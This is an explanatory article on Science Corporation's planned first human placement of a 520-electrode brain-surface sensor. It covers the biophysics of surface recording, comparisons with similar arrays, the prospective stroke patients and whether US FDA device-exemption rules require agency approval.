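# Science Corporation's planned first human test of its biohybrid brain sensor

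## What is Science Corporation preparing to do, and how far has it got?

Science Corporation is an American company that builds brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that carry signals between the nervous system and a computer in one or both directions. In April 2026 news outlets reported that the company was preparing to put its first sensor on a human brain. The sensor is a pea-sized chip with 520 electrodes, small electrical contacts that pick up voltage from nearby nerve cells. A surgeon would lay it on the surface of the brain during an operation the patient needs anyway. By early December 2026 the company had not announced that any patient had received one.

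This first sensor has 520 electrodes, contains no living neurons and only records brain activity. It is a step towards a "biohybrid" device, which would hold lab-grown neurons inside its electronics. Once that device is on the brain, the neurons should grow connections into the brain, so that signals pass between chip and brain through living cells. Headlines tend to mention the sensor and the biohybrid device together, which can give the impression that the first sensor contains neurons. The headline of The Next Web's *Science Corp is preparing to place its first brain sensor* (2026), for instance, includes the phrase "betting biology will beat electrodes", and the article explains only further down that the first placement leaves the biology out.

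### The operation

The first patient may be someone who has had a stroke. A large stroke can make the brain swell, and because the skull can't expand, surgeons sometimes remove a piece of bone to relieve the pressure, an operation called a craniectomy. While the brain is exposed, the surgeon could place the sensor on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, without pushing anything into the tissue or opening the skull just for the experiment. According to The Next Web, Murat Günel, the Yale neurosurgeon who leads the clinical work, wants to learn from these early cases whether the chip is safe in that position and can record brain activity.

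The company is seeking approval for this step from institutional review boards (IRBs), the hospital and university committees that must approve research on people. It does not intend to ask the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval. Günel was already in talks with some of the boards in April.

Another team has already tested a device during an operation the patient was having anyway. Michigan Medicine's *University of Michigan team leads first in-human recording* describes how the neurosurgeon Matthew Willsey and colleagues briefly implanted a 421-microelectrode device from the rival company Paradromics in a person having a temporal lobectomy. That operation removes a part of the brain that causes seizures. The device recorded signals. A test like this shows only that the hardware can pick up signals in a living human brain, and it doesn't treat the patient.

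The Next Web does not report how many patients would receive Science's sensor or how long the chip would stay in place. The duration matters because twenty minutes on the cortex would be enough to find out whether the chip detects a signal, but would reveal very little about infection, scarring or a slow decline in the recordings, which all take days or months to appear.

### Neurons, electrodes and BCIs

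The human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that take in signals, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries signals out. When the neuron is at rest, the voltage inside it is about 70 thousandths of a volt lower than in the fluid around it. Input from other neurons pushes this voltage up or down. If it rises past a threshold, channels in the cell's membrane open, charged sodium atoms rush in, and the voltage shoots up and drops back within a millisecond or two. This pulse is called a spike, or action potential. A neuron's spikes look much alike, so most of the information is in when they occur and how often.

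A spike runs down the axon to its endings, where the neuron meets other cells at junctions called synapses. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and slightly changes the voltage of the next cell. A single neuron in the cortex can have thousands of synapses, so whether it fires depends on the running total of many small voltage changes.

Different regions of the cortex have different functions. One strip controls voluntary movement, an area at the back of the head processes vision, and others handle touch, hearing or language. The signals a sensor can pick up therefore depend heavily on where it lies. This limits the planned test, because the patient's medical problem determines where the skull is open, and the surgeon can't simply choose the most interesting area.

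Electrodes can record brain activity because active neurons change the voltage of the fluid around them. An electrode right next to a cell can record that cell's individual spikes. An electrode on the brain's surface is further from most cells and mainly records the field potential, the slower voltage that many neurons produce together. Engineers call each independent line of recording or stimulation a channel, and a device's channel count is a rough guide to how much it could record at once.

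Works in Progress' *Brain-computer interfaces* (2025) defines BCIs as systems that read the electrical activity of neurons and pass it on as instructions to an external device. The person first tries to do something specific, such as moving a hand or saying a word, while the implant records. Software learns which patterns of activity go with which attempts. It then estimates from new activity what the person is trying to do, and sends that estimate to a cursor, a robotic arm or a speech synthesiser.

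*UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Through his implant he has spoken with 99% accuracy over two years of independent daily use, and he works full time. Günel has given only safety and recording as aims for Science's first sensor, and a patient recovering from a craniectomy would not use it to speak or steer a cursor.

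A BCI can also make nearby neurons fire by passing a small current through an electrode. Science's eye implant, PRIMA, is a BCI of this sort, which stimulates cells in the retina to restore some sight. The biohybrid device would both read from its neurons with electrodes and make them fire with light.

Science's sensor would sit on top of the cortex. Neuralink pushes fine threads into the cortex, and Synchron inserts its electrodes through a blood vessel.

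### The people

Max Hodak, Science's founder and chief executive, studied biomedical engineering at Duke University and graduated in 2012. According to Duke Capital Partners' *Founder Spotlight*, he joined neuroscience research there that is usually reserved for graduate students, while also starting companies. (Duke Capital Partners has a stake in Science, so its profile is friendly.) In 2016 he co-founded Neuralink, the brain-implant company associated with Elon Musk. Dina (2026) reports in *Max Hodak's brain-computer interface for 'form vision' raises $400m* that he was its president for four years, and Nuwer (2026) reports in *Max Hodak* that this ended in early 2021.

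Alan Mardinly founded Science with Hodak later that year. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) covers a patent that the US patent office granted to Neuralink on 17 November 2026. Both men are among its 12 inventors. The patent describes neurons grown outside the body and laid on the cortex, where they send fibres down into the brain. Neuralink filed its first application in September 2021, and the underlying experiments took place in mice at Neuralink. So the idea behind Science's biohybrid programme has roots at its founders' previous company, which is now seeking legal protection for its own version.

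It is hard to tell whether the patent will cause Science any trouble. According to Inside BCI, it has not been disclosed whether Neuralink has licensed the patent to anyone. The recording-only sensor looks safe, though, since every claim in the patent requires living cells that grow into the brain.

Murat Günel is the third central figure and the newest. *Science Appoints Murat Günel, MD, as Medical Director for Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Hodak, 2026) announced his appointment on 31 March 2026. His job is to help lead the company's BCI work, including the clinical and surgical side of the biohybrid project. According to The Next Web, the appointment followed two years of discussions between him and Hodak.

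Günel is keeping his jobs as chair of neurosurgery at Yale School of Medicine and neurosurgeon-in-chief of the Yale New Haven Health System. His research concerns how the cortex develops and how genes contribute to brain disorders. He brings surgical expertise to a company that already knows how to make chips and engineer cells. But he would be performing the company's first operations while holding a post there. An ethics board would want to examine that closely, particularly if the patients come from his own hospital.

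### Dates so far

- 2021: Hodak and Mardinly found Science Corporation.
- November 2024: the company's researchers post a preprint, a paper that has not yet gone through peer review, on mice with neuron-filled devices on their brains.
- 5 March 2026: Bloomberg's *Neuralink Rival Science Raises $230 Million for Eye Implant* (2026) reports new money for PRIMA and for more advanced brain devices.
- 31 March 2026: Günel becomes medical director for BCIs.
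- 14 April 2026: the plan for the 520-electrode sensor appears in the press.
- 17 November 2026: Science announces a further $400 million. Some of it will go to the biohybrid project, according to Stan (2026), in *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant*.
- The same week: Hodak gives Bloomberg a target date for testing living neurons in a person.

### Two forecasts for two devices

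In April, Günel, who is responsible for running the trials of the recording-only sensor, called a 2027 start "optimistic". That sounds like a warning that they may well begin later.

According to Inside BCI, Hodak told Bloomberg that the company hopes to test the device with living neurons in a person within 16 months, which would mean by about March 2028. The company has picked the first disease it wants to treat but hasn't said which. BigGo Finance's *Science Corp Raises $400 Million at $3.5 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports that Günel has said the approach might eventually help with Parkinson's disease, but it would be a stretch to infer that Parkinson's is the first target.

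These dates leave little time between the two projects. If the recording-only sensor goes into its first patient in 2027 and Hodak's hope comes true at the last possible moment, between three and fourteen months would separate the first bare chip on a human brain from the first chip with neurons in it. In that time the company would have to study how the hardware behaves on human cortex, make any necessary changes, and get permission to transplant genetically modified cells. It may plan to overlap these steps. Work on the cells can continue before the first patient receives the sensor, and a delay to the sensor need not delay the other project by the same amount. Still, if the sensor is meant to test the hardware before the cells go in, the company will want the sensor's results first.

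There are other reasons to treat the 16 months as uncertain. Hodak was expressing a hope, in the week of a large funding announcement. In its essay on biohybrid interfaces, Science Corporation acknowledges "very steep technical challenges" in making a version fit for the clinic, and the risk that a patient's immune system will reject the cells. *Biohybrid*, the company's outline of the design, describes hundreds of thousands of electrodes and as many tiny lights, while the first sensor has 520 electrodes and no reported lights. In April The Next Web judged the approach to be years from validation. That doesn't strictly contradict Hodak, since a first test in one person could happen long before anyone knows whether the device works well.

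### Where things stood in December 2026

There is no sign in the news about the company up to early December 2026 that a surgeon has placed a sensor or that a review board has approved the study. The brain sensor did not feature in any of Science's four most recent announcements, all from mid-November. These were about the new funding, a patient with Stargardt disease (an inherited form of sight loss) using PRIMA, three-year results from the PRIMA trial, and the appointment of a new company president.

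Review boards don't usually publish their decisions, so one could have approved the test without the public knowing. But a company raising $400 million would have had a strong reason to announce the first placement of its sensor in a human brain. The lack of such an announcement in November suggests fairly strongly that it had not happened by then.

The biohybrid device is at an earlier stage. Dina, relaying a TechCrunch report, wrote in November that Science was still designing the first human trials with Günel. All published testing has been in animals, and it is a little unclear whether that work is finished. BigGo Finance, which mostly repackages other outlets' reporting, describes the implant as still in animal testing in its text but lists the animal testing as complete in its summary table. The first description is safer to rely on, since the human trials are still being designed.

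## What can 520 electrodes resting on the brain record?

Science's sensor lies on the surface of the brain, so it should record mostly field potentials and few, if any, spikes. Similar arrays in people have still recorded enough to tell some hand gestures apart well above chance, though far from reliably.

### How the voltage fades with distance

The voltage around an active neuron comes from current flowing through the surrounding fluid, which conducts electricity imperfectly.

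Suppose that a current I flows out of a single point and spreads evenly in all directions. At a distance r it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πr², so each unit of area carries I/(4πr²). Dividing this by the tissue's conductivity σ, a measure of how easily current passes through it, gives the strength of the electric field at that distance. Adding up the field from r outwards gives the voltage:

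V = I / (4πσr)

Reasonable round numbers are 10 nanoamps (billionths of an amp) for the current and 0.3 siemens per metre for the conductivity. With these values, the formula gives about 53 microvolts (millionths of a volt) at 50 micrometres (0.05 millimetres) from the neuron and under 3 microvolts at 1 millimetre.

A real neuron's voltage fades faster with distance than the simple formula predicts. The current that leaves a neuron at one place has to enter it at another, so a neuron is more like a source and a drain side by side than a lone source. An electrode close to the source picks up mostly the source's voltage. Far away, the source and drain are at nearly the same distance from the electrode, so their opposite voltages almost cancel. If they are 100 micrometres apart and in line with an electrode 1 millimetre away, the voltage is only about 0.27 microvolts, a tenth of what the simple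 formula gives. At this range, doubling the distance cuts the voltage to about a quarter rather than a half.

An electrode can sense a neuron's spike from at most about 140 micrometres away, according to *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons*, a 2025 review of recording technology by Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues. To tell one neuron's spikes from another's, the electrode must be closer, within about 30 micrometres according to one experiment the review cites.

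The outermost layer of the human cortex is roughly 250 micrometres thick and contains few cell bodies, so most cell bodies are at least that far from a contact on the surface. Even the simple formula gives only about 11 microvolts at the surface for a cell just below that layer.

The electronics also add noise. One comparison is BISC, a brain-surface chip from a team at Columbia and Stanford. *A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface with 65,536 electrodes and 1,024 channels* (2025) reports that the chip's noise is about 7.7 microvolts when it records from 256 channels and 16.5 microvolts when it records from 1,024. A single spike of a few microvolts would be lost in that noise. Researchers can recover very weak signals by averaging many repeats, but only if they know when each repeat happened, and for a spike they usually don't.

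### What does reach the surface

Field potentials reach the brain's surface because many neurons contribute to them at once. Much of the voltage comes from currents at synapses, which last longer than spikes and so are more likely to overlap. Many of the cortex's larger neurons also lie side by side, at right angles to the surface, so their voltages add up instead of cancelling.

The strength of the signal at the surface depends heavily on the neurons' timing. If 1,000 neurons each contribute 0.27 microvolts and all act in step, the total is 270 microvolts, which is easy to record. If their timing is random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of neurons, to about 9 microvolts. A surface electrode is therefore good at detecting a large group of neurons acting together, but bad at detecting a small group that behaves differently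 from its neighbours.

Faster fluctuations carry more local information. Researchers pay particular attention to "high gamma" activity, above roughly 60 to 80 cycles per second. When a person moves, this activity rises over the part of the cortex that controls the movement, and it spreads less widely than slower rhythms do. It gives a rough measure of how active the neurons near an electrode are, but doesn't show which ones are active.

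*New thin-film surface electrode array enables brain mapping with high spatial acuity* (Konerding, Froriep and colleagues, 2018) compared recordings from the surface and the inside of the cortex in guinea pigs. The team laid a grid of electrodes over the part of the cortex that processes sound, then pushed penetrating electrodes through openings in the grid, so that both recorded at the same time. The surface grid needed a stronger stimulus to detect a response than the penetrating electrodes did, but it still gave a fast and reliable map of which places responded to which pitches.

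### Can a surface electrode ever record a spike?

Electrodes resting on the brain seem able to record spikes sometimes. The BISC team, citing earlier work, says dense surface arrays have already made this possible.

The distances above limit how much such a result can mean, though. A contact could record spikes from a cell just beneath it, but the large neurons that send commands from the motor cortex towards the muscles lie more than a millimetre down. The contact also has to be small, because it averages the voltage over its whole area. A spike is strong only over a patch some tens of micrometres wide, so a large contact weakens the recorded spike.

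BISC's contacts are 14 micrometres wide, and it can sample each of 256 channels 33,900 times a second, which is easily fast enough for spikes. But its published animal tests are mainly about field potentials. In the pig and arm-movement experiments, the team filtered out everything above 300 cycles per second, which removes most of a spike.

Recordings from dense arrays may contain more information about single cells than anyone has yet extracted. *Microscale organization and separability of upper extremity representations* (Borges, Qureshi and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether such arrays could isolate signals equivalent to the firing of one or a few neurons deeper in the cortex. Its analysis covers 80 to 200 cycles per second and couldn't settle the question. Science's sensor should record field potentials, and may also pick up a few spikes if its contacts turn out to be small enough.

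### How far apart are Science's electrodes?

Science Corporation does not appear to have published a specification for the sensor. Its page on the biohybrid programme describes the later device, and The Next Web gives only the number of electrodes and the comparison with a pea, so any figure for the electrode spacing has to be an estimate.

If the 520 electrodes are spread evenly over a circle the width of a pea, about 8 millimetres, they would sit roughly 0.3 millimetres apart. The circle has an area of about 50 square millimetres, which gives each electrode about 0.097 square millimetres, or a square with sides of 0.31 millimetres. The spacing would be 0.23 millimetres for a 6-millimetre pea and 0.39 millimetres for a 10-millimetre pea.

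The estimate also assumes that the electrodes cover the whole face of the chip, but they may not. On BISC they cover only about 35% of it. If the same is true of Science's chip, the electrodes would be a little under 0.2 millimetres apart and would cover less than 20 square millimetres of brain.

Either spacing is small by medical standards. Borges and colleagues give the usual spacing in clinical surface grids as 1 to 10 millimetres. An array needs at least two electrodes per repeat to capture a repeating pattern of voltage, so electrodes 0.3 millimetres apart could resolve patterns that repeat every 0.6 millimetres or more.

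The small area is probably the greater limitation. The human cortex has a surface area of about 2,000 square centimetres, much of it hidden in folds, and a pea-sized chip would cover about one four-thousandth of the total.

Several other things that affect the signal are unknown, including the size of each contact, the noise of the electronics, and whether the chip bends. Bending matters because the brain is curved. If a rigid chip 8 millimetres wide rested on cortex curved like a ball 4 centimetres across, and the tissue didn't give way, the chip's edges would be about 0.4 millimetres above the surface, a large gap compared with the distances over which these signals fade.

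### Precision Neuroscience's film

The Layer 7 array, from the New York company Precision Neuroscience, is the device most similar to Science's sensor that surgeons have already used in people. It is a flexible plastic film 22 micrometres thick, much thinner than a sheet of paper, with 1,024 platinum contacts on a 12-millimetre square. Of these, 977 are 50 micrometres wide, and the rest are larger, including five that serve as references. The contacts are 0.4 millimetres apart, close to the estimated spacing of Science's sensor, but the film covers nearly three times the area.

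In October 2025, *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published Precision Neuroscience's study of its first five patients, who received the film during standard neurosurgical procedures. The headline of the company's press release (Precision Neuroscience, 2025) describes a high-bandwidth interface "Achieved Without Open Surgery", but the release connects the new technique, which slides the film in through a narrow slit in the skull, with the animal studies. Hale (2025), in *Precision Neuroscience study explores first human recipients*, reports that the film both recorded data and delivered stimulation, and that the FDA cleared the device in 2025.

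Surgeons have also used several films at once. Mount Sinai (2024) reports that its researchers placed 4,096 electrodes, the equivalent of four films, on one person's brain in early 2024, a record at the time. A co-founder of Precision works there as a neurosurgeon. The researchers had begun to distinguish individual fingers in the brain area that processes touch, and to map language areas during awake epilepsy surgery.

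The most detailed results come from the preprint by Borges and colleagues, some of whom work for Precision. They recorded from 11 people who were having electrodes placed deep in the brain to treat Parkinson's disease or essential tremor, a disorder that causes shaking. Patients are awake for part of this operation, so they can follow instructions. The surgeon made a small hole in the skull and slid the film under the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, towards the "hand knob", a bump in the motor cortex that controls the hand. The team then had 20 to 25 minutes for the experiment.

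Patients copied the gestures for rock, paper and scissors from a screen while a glove tracked their fingers. Over the motor cortex, high-gamma activity began to rise about a quarter of a second before the hand moved and returned to baseline about two-thirds of a second after the movement started.

The team then trained software to identify the movement from the recording. For three patients who made four kinds of movement, the software was right 50 to 53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Two other patients' recordings had six categories, and the software was right 50% of the time for one patient but only 23% for the other, compared with about 17% for guessing. In a simpler test, the software had to tell an open hand from a closed one. It averaged about 75% across the four patients with usable recordings from the motor cortex, compared with 50% for guessing, but results varied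 widely between patients.

These numbers come from the better recordings. Three of the 11 patients showed no significant change in activity during the gestures. The team left three more out of the decoding, two because the response was too brief or weak when averaged, and one because a wide groove in the brain lay under the film. More data and better software could well raise the scores, since each recording held only 20 to 60 trials and the team deliberately used a simple decoding method. The team did all the decoding afterward, so no patient used it to control a device.

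The maps from this study suggest what a pea-sized sensor might capture. In one patient, the area that became active for a single finger ranged from 3.4 square millimetres for the thumb to 6 square millimetres for the ring finger. About 35 of Science's electrodes would cover the thumb's area. The shoulder's area was 41 square millimetres, enough to fill most of the chip. But the areas overlapped heavily, with the smaller ones nested inside the larger. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical areas), the ring and index fingers scored 0.88. With more electrodes, a sensor can map the edges of these areas more sharply, but it can't separate movements that activate almost the same patch of cortex. Borges and colleagues conclude that whole-hand gestures may be a more practical target for surface devices than individual fingers.

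Placement was a problem too. The surgeons aimed for the hand knob every time, but the films ended up over several different folds of the brain. Science's surgeons would be placing a smaller chip, and they would have less choice about where to put it because the location of the opening in the skull depends on the patient's injury.

Investors seem to think surface recording has a future without living neurons. Precision raised $250 million in September 2026 at a reported valuation of just over $1 billion, in a round co-led by the investor Bill Ackman (Dina, 2026, *'The brain can recover'*).

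### The BISC chip

BISC (short for "bioelectronic interface system to the cortex") packs electrodes much more densely. The chip is 12 millimetres square and less than 50 micrometres thick, thin enough to bend with the brain. It carries 65,536 electrodes less than 0.03 millimetres apart, along with the circuits that amplify the signals and send them out by radio. A unit worn on the head powers the chip and receives its data, so no wire passes through the skin.

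The BISC chip cannot record from all of its electrodes at once because its radio link is too slow. It can send either 256 channels at 33,900 samples a second or 1,024 channels at a quarter of that rate, which is about 8.7 million samples a second in total either way. Electrode counts can therefore be misleading. BISC has 126 times as many electrodes as Science's sensor, but at most about twice as many simultaneous channels, assuming that Science's chip can record from all 520 electrodes at once.

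The BISC team tested the chip in pigs and monkeys. Two weeks after implanting it in a pig, the researchers anaesthetised the animal and stimulated a nerve in its leg and four places on its snout. Software correctly identified which of the five places had been stimulated from about 98% of the recordings. This is much easier than decoding a voluntary gesture, because the experimenters controlled the timing and strength of each stimulus and repeated it 100 times at each place.

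The team predicted how fast a monkey's wrist was moving forwards or backwards as the animal reached for a wand. The correlation between predicted and actual speed was 0.53, so the prediction accounted for a little over a quarter of the variation. The researchers had to discard 76 of the 256 channels because the signal had exceeded the amplifier's range at some point. They also had to subtract a rhythm that they attributed to the monkey's heartbeat. Science may face both problems, and if it lost the same share of channels, it would have about 365 of 520 left.

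The longest test lasted 64 days, with the chip over a monkey's visual cortex. The team showed the monkey striped patterns at different angles, a new one every 50 milliseconds, and trained a neural network to estimate the angle from the recordings. The recordings carried about 2.3 bits of information about each pattern, or 45 bits a second. The team also mapped which part of the visual field each electrode responded to, and these maps barely moved between day 36 and day 62. This is good evidence that a chip lying on the cortex can record consistently for weeks, at least in one monkey.

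The monkey experiments also partly support close spacing. The chip recorded waves of activity travelling across the cortex, with details a few tenths of a millimetre in size. Dense recordings of these waves distinguished the positions of dots on a screen better than sparser ones. Science's sensor, with electrodes 0.3 millimetres apart, would probably record the larger features and blur the finest ones.

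All of these decoding results come from animals. Columbia Engineering says in its announcement of the chip that short recordings in patients during surgery are under way.

### Other surface arrays

Surgeons have recorded from the brain's surface for decades, usually with coarse grids. NSF's *Next-generation grids capture detailed brain signals* puts the usual number of sensors at 16 to 64 and describes grids from the University of California San Diego with 1,024 or 2,048 sensors that have recorded from the human brain.

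Researchers have used fewer contacts over a wider area to decode speech. *High-resolution neural recordings improve the accuracy of speech decoding* describes two arrays that surgeons placed during operations. One had 128 contacts 1.33 millimetres apart and was narrow enough to fit through the small hole surgeons make for deep brain stimulation. The other had 256 contacts 1.72 millimetres apart and was for patients whose surgeon had opened a larger window in the skull. Both arrays were coarser than Precision's film, but they still improved on earlier grids.

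| Array | Electrodes | Spacing | Area covered | Tested in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science's sensor | 520 | about 0.3 mm (estimate) | about 50 mm² (estimate) | no announced patient |
| Precision's Layer 7 | 1,024 | 0.4 mm | 144 mm² | people, during surgery |
| BISC | 65,536, up to 1,024 at once | under 0.03 mm | 50 mm² | pigs and monkeys; human recordings under way |
| Smaller speech array | 128 | 1.33 mm | about 190 mm² | people, during surgery |
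| Larger speech array | 256 | 1.72 mm | about 680 mm² | people, during surgery |

As a plain recording device, Science's sensor would not be a significant advance. Other teams have already put more electrodes on the human brain and covered more of it, though the sensor's electrodes are probably spaced a little more closely than those in Precision's film.

### What could a first recording establish?

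A first placement could show whether the chip picks up brain activity, how noisy the recording is, and how many of the 520 electrodes work. An operating theatre is full of electrical equipment, and the brain moves with every heartbeat and breath, so a chip that performs well on the bench could do worse on a patient. The team could compare the noise with BISC's 8 to 17 microvolts, as long as both measurements cover the same frequency range.

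It would be harder to show that the signal means something. Precision's patients were awake and could gesture on request, but someone having an emergency operation for a swollen brain will normally be under general anaesthetic. The stroke may also have damaged the tissue near the chip. The pig experiment suggests that the team could instead stimulate a nerve in the patient's arm and look for a response, provided the chip lies over the right area and the stroke has spared the pathway from the arm to the brain.

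The test could also reveal immediate safety problems, such as bleeding or overheating. The BISC team cites a guideline of at most 0.5 milliwatts of power per square millimetre of implant, which would allow about 25 milliwatts for a 50-square-millimetre chip.

The BISC team examined a pig's brain under the microscope five weeks after surgery. Two of the three stains they used showed normal tissue directly below the chip, but the third showed a mild reaction by the brain's immune cells that reached into the deeper tissue. The team also found a small injury near the chip's edge, which they blamed on the strip used to slide it into place. Nobody can examine a living patient's brain this way, so a lack of visible harm in the first patients would not rule out similar damage.

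The first recording could not show anything about living neurons, including whether they would survive on the chip, grow into a human brain or form useful connections there. It also would not test the kind of recording the later biohybrid device depends on, in which electrodes detect the firing of neurons held right beside them inside the device. For a neuron 10 micrometres away, the simple formula gives about 265 microvolts, a hundred times the figure for a cell 1 millimetre away. A noise level that hides every spike from the brain below might therefore be acceptable in the biohybrid device, and a clear field potential from the first sensor would be little evidence of how well that device could read its own cells.

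## Who would the first patients be, and can the test skip FDA approval?

Science can probably test its sensor without FDA approval if the surgeon removes it before closing the wound. The argument for skipping approval is much weaker if the sensor stays in the patient's head. Neither The Next Web nor TechCrunch's *Max Hodak's Science Corp. is preparing to place its first sensor* (2026) reports which the company plans to do.

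Both reports give stroke only as an example of a condition that already requires major brain surgery, so the first participant could instead have a brain tumour or epilepsy. Stroke is the hardest of these cases because the surgery is urgent and the patient often can't consent.

### Craniectomy after a stroke

The strokes that lead to a craniectomy are usually caused by a blockage of the middle cerebral artery, which supplies most of the outer side of one half of the brain. Tissue that loses its blood supply dies and swells with water, and the swelling tends to peak two to five days after the stroke. The swollen half then pushes against the healthy half and down towards the brainstem, which controls breathing.

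To relieve the pressure, the surgeon makes a large curved cut in the scalp, saws out a piece of skull at least 12 centimetres across, and opens the dura so the brain can bulge outwards. The surgeon then lays a loose patch over the brain and closes the scalp over it, but leaves the bone out. A second operation, called a cranioplasty, closes the gap in the skull weeks or months later.

The operation saves many lives but leaves many survivors with severe disabilities. *Early decompressive surgery in malignant infarction of the middle cerebral artery* (Vahedi et al., 2007) pooled three European trials with 93 patients aged 18 to 60. The trials randomly assigned patients to surgery or to medical treatment alone, starting within 48 hours of the stroke. A year later, 78% of the surgery group were alive, but only 43% could walk without help. With medical treatment alone, the figures were 29% and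 21%.

Older patients do worse after hemicraniectomy. *Hemicraniectomy in Older Patients with Extensive Middle-Cerebral-Artery Stroke* (Jüttler et al., 2014) covered 112 patients aged 61 or over. Surgery cut deaths from 70% to 33%, but nobody in either group recovered enough to have only a slight disability.

The surgeon would most naturally place the sensor after opening the dura and before putting the patch on. By then the pressure has fallen, so the experiment wouldn't delay the life-saving part of the operation. It would still keep the patient under anaesthetic and the brain exposed for longer.

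Most of the exposed cortex would be in the area the blocked artery normally supplies, and much of it would be dead or dying. The surgeon would probably have to find surviving cortex near the edge of the opening to record anything useful.

These patients are also so ill that it would be hard to tell whether the chip had harmed them. Seizures, bleeding and infection all happen after a craniectomy without any experimental device. A handful of patients is also too few to show that the chip is safe. Even if ten patients had no complications from the chip, the true complication rate could be as high as 26%, because at that rate ten patients would all avoid complications about one time in 20.

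### How US law sorts device studies

eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions* (1980), part 812 of title 21 of the US federal regulations, divides most studies of experimental devices into two groups. If the device is a significant-risk device, the company running the study needs an investigational device exemption (IDE) from the FDA before starting. Otherwise, approval from an IRB is normally enough.

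A significant-risk device is one that presents "a potential for serious risk" to a participant's health, safety or welfare, and also meets at least one of these conditions:

- The company intends it as an implant.
- Its use is in supporting or sustaining human life.
- Its use is of substantial importance in diagnosing or treating disease, or in preventing impairment of health.
- It presents a potential for serious risk in some other way.

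The last condition is a catch-all, so whether a device counts as significant-risk depends on its potential for serious risk, not on whether it is an implant.

Under these rules, an implant is a device that is placed in a surgical or natural cavity of the body and is meant to stay there for at least 30 days. The FDA can also treat a device that stays in for less time as an implant if it thinks this is necessary to protect public health.

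The decision then goes through several hands:

1. The sponsor, here Science, makes the first judgement. If it thinks the risk is not significant, it gives the IRB a brief explanation of why.
2. The IRB decides whether it agrees, and also whether the study is acceptable at all.
3. If the answer to both is yes, the study can begin. In law, it then counts as having an approved FDA application, although the company never submitted one.
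4. If the IRB thinks the device does present a significant risk, the company must report this to the FDA within five working days. It can't begin until the FDA approves an application or 30 days pass after the agency receives one without the FDA objecting.
5. The FDA can overrule both the company and the IRB by telling the company that it needs to apply.

The reporting rule in step 4 matters because Günel has been talking to more than one board. If one of them formally rejected the company's view of the risk, Science couldn't take the same proposal to a more lenient board without the FDA finding out.

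The FDA's guidance on this decision, *Significant Risk and Nonsignificant Risk Medical Device Studies* (2006), tells boards to judge how the study would use the device, including any extra procedures, and not the device alone. Its examples of significant-risk devices include implanted intracranial pressure monitors, the thin probes that neurosurgeons place inside the skull to track swelling. That comparison makes it harder for Science Corporation to argue that its chip, which it also wants to leave inside the skull, is not a significant risk.

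### What the company would still have to do

Avoiding an FDA application would not put the study outside FDA rules. According to eCFR, Science would still have to:

- label the sensor as an investigational device and describe its known hazards
- make sure that the investigators obtain informed consent from each participant
- monitor the study and keep records that FDA inspectors can examine
- report its evaluation of any unexpected serious harm to the FDA and the boards within 10 working days
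- stop the study within five working days of concluding that such a harm poses an unreasonable risk
- send the boards a progress report at least once a year and a final report within six months of the end
- avoid promoting the device or presenting it as safe or effective.

The test would mainly lack the FDA's review before the first operation. A full application includes the results of all earlier laboratory and animal tests, a detailed account of how the company makes the device, and an analysis of the added risks to participants. An IRB can ask for the same documents, but it may have nobody who can judge whether a new chip's insulation will hold, a kind of question FDA staff review routinely.

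The FDA has a 30-day limit for its decision, though preparing the application can take much longer. Science could also ask the FDA to rule on the level of risk without submitting a full application. That would be a fairly easy way to settle the matter, and the company's position would be more convincing if the FDA agreed.

### How much risk would a tiny chip add?

Science argues that the chip poses no significant risk because it is tiny and the patients are having major brain surgery anyway. The second reason is stronger, because these patients face the danger of having their skulls opened with or without the chip. The regulations give some support to counting only the added risk, since the risk analysis in a full application covers the "increased risks" that the study creates.

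The chip's small size is less reassuring, because even a small object can tear a vein on the brain's surface or carry bacteria into the wound, and either could kill a patient. A smaller chip makes some of these accidents less likely, but the legal test concerns the potential for serious harm as well as its likelihood.

There is no good estimate of how often surface BCIs cause infection or bleeding. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Xing, Zhang and Tu, 2026) reports that the long-term record for surface devices still consists of individual cases and small programmes. One person used a surface implant at home for five years, and another had one for seven and a half years. The review concludes that surface arrays have a different set of long-term risks from penetrating electrodes, and not necessarily a smaller one.

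The best large body of evidence comes from epilepsy surgery, where surgeons often leave a grid of electrodes on the brain for days or weeks to find where a patient's seizures begin. *Adverse events related to extraoperative invasive EEG monitoring with subdural grid electrodes* (Arya and colleagues, 2013), one of the review's sources, pooled 21 studies with 2,542 patients. About 4.0% had bleeding inside the skull, 2.3% had an infection there, and 3.0% had a superficial infection. Up to 3.5% needed another operation to treat a complication.

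These figures are probably too high for Science's chip. The grids are much larger, their wires pass out through the skin, and some of the bleeding comes from opening the skull, which a stroke patient would need anyway. But the figures show that an object left on the brain's surface can cause serious harm. If the chip had even a quarter of the grids' bleeding risk, about one patient in 100 would have a bleed because of it.

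Xing and colleagues also give figures for BrainGate, a long-running US trial of electrodes that pierce the cortex and connect to a socket on the head. Its 14 participants had 68 device-related problems over 12,203 days, or about one every six months per person. Six were serious. About half of the 68 involved irritation or other skin changes around the incision or socket, and nobody had a device-related infection in the skull that needed hospital treatment.

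Some individual BrainGate cases are more relevant to stroke patients than the totals. Two participants with earlier traumatic brain injuries had seizures four days after surgery, when their preventive medicine was missing or interrupted. A third, who had a history of blood clots in the lung, developed another while doctors were withholding blood thinners after the operation. People who have just had a stroke are also prone to seizures and clots, so their other medical problems may matter more than the chip's design.

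### If the surgeon takes the sensor out again

If the chip spends 20 minutes on the cortex and comes out before the patch goes on, most of the long-term dangers disappear. No foreign object remains for bacteria to grow on, no wire crosses the skin, and the patient doesn't need another operation to remove anything. The chip would also be in place for far less than the 30 days that would make it an implant.

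The surgeon could still damage a vein while placing or lifting the chip, and a swollen brain is easier to injure than a healthy one. A fault in the electronics could also pass current into the tissue. But a craniectomy leaves an opening large enough for the surgeon to set the chip directly on the cortex, without an insertion strip like the one that seems to have injured the pig in the BISC test.

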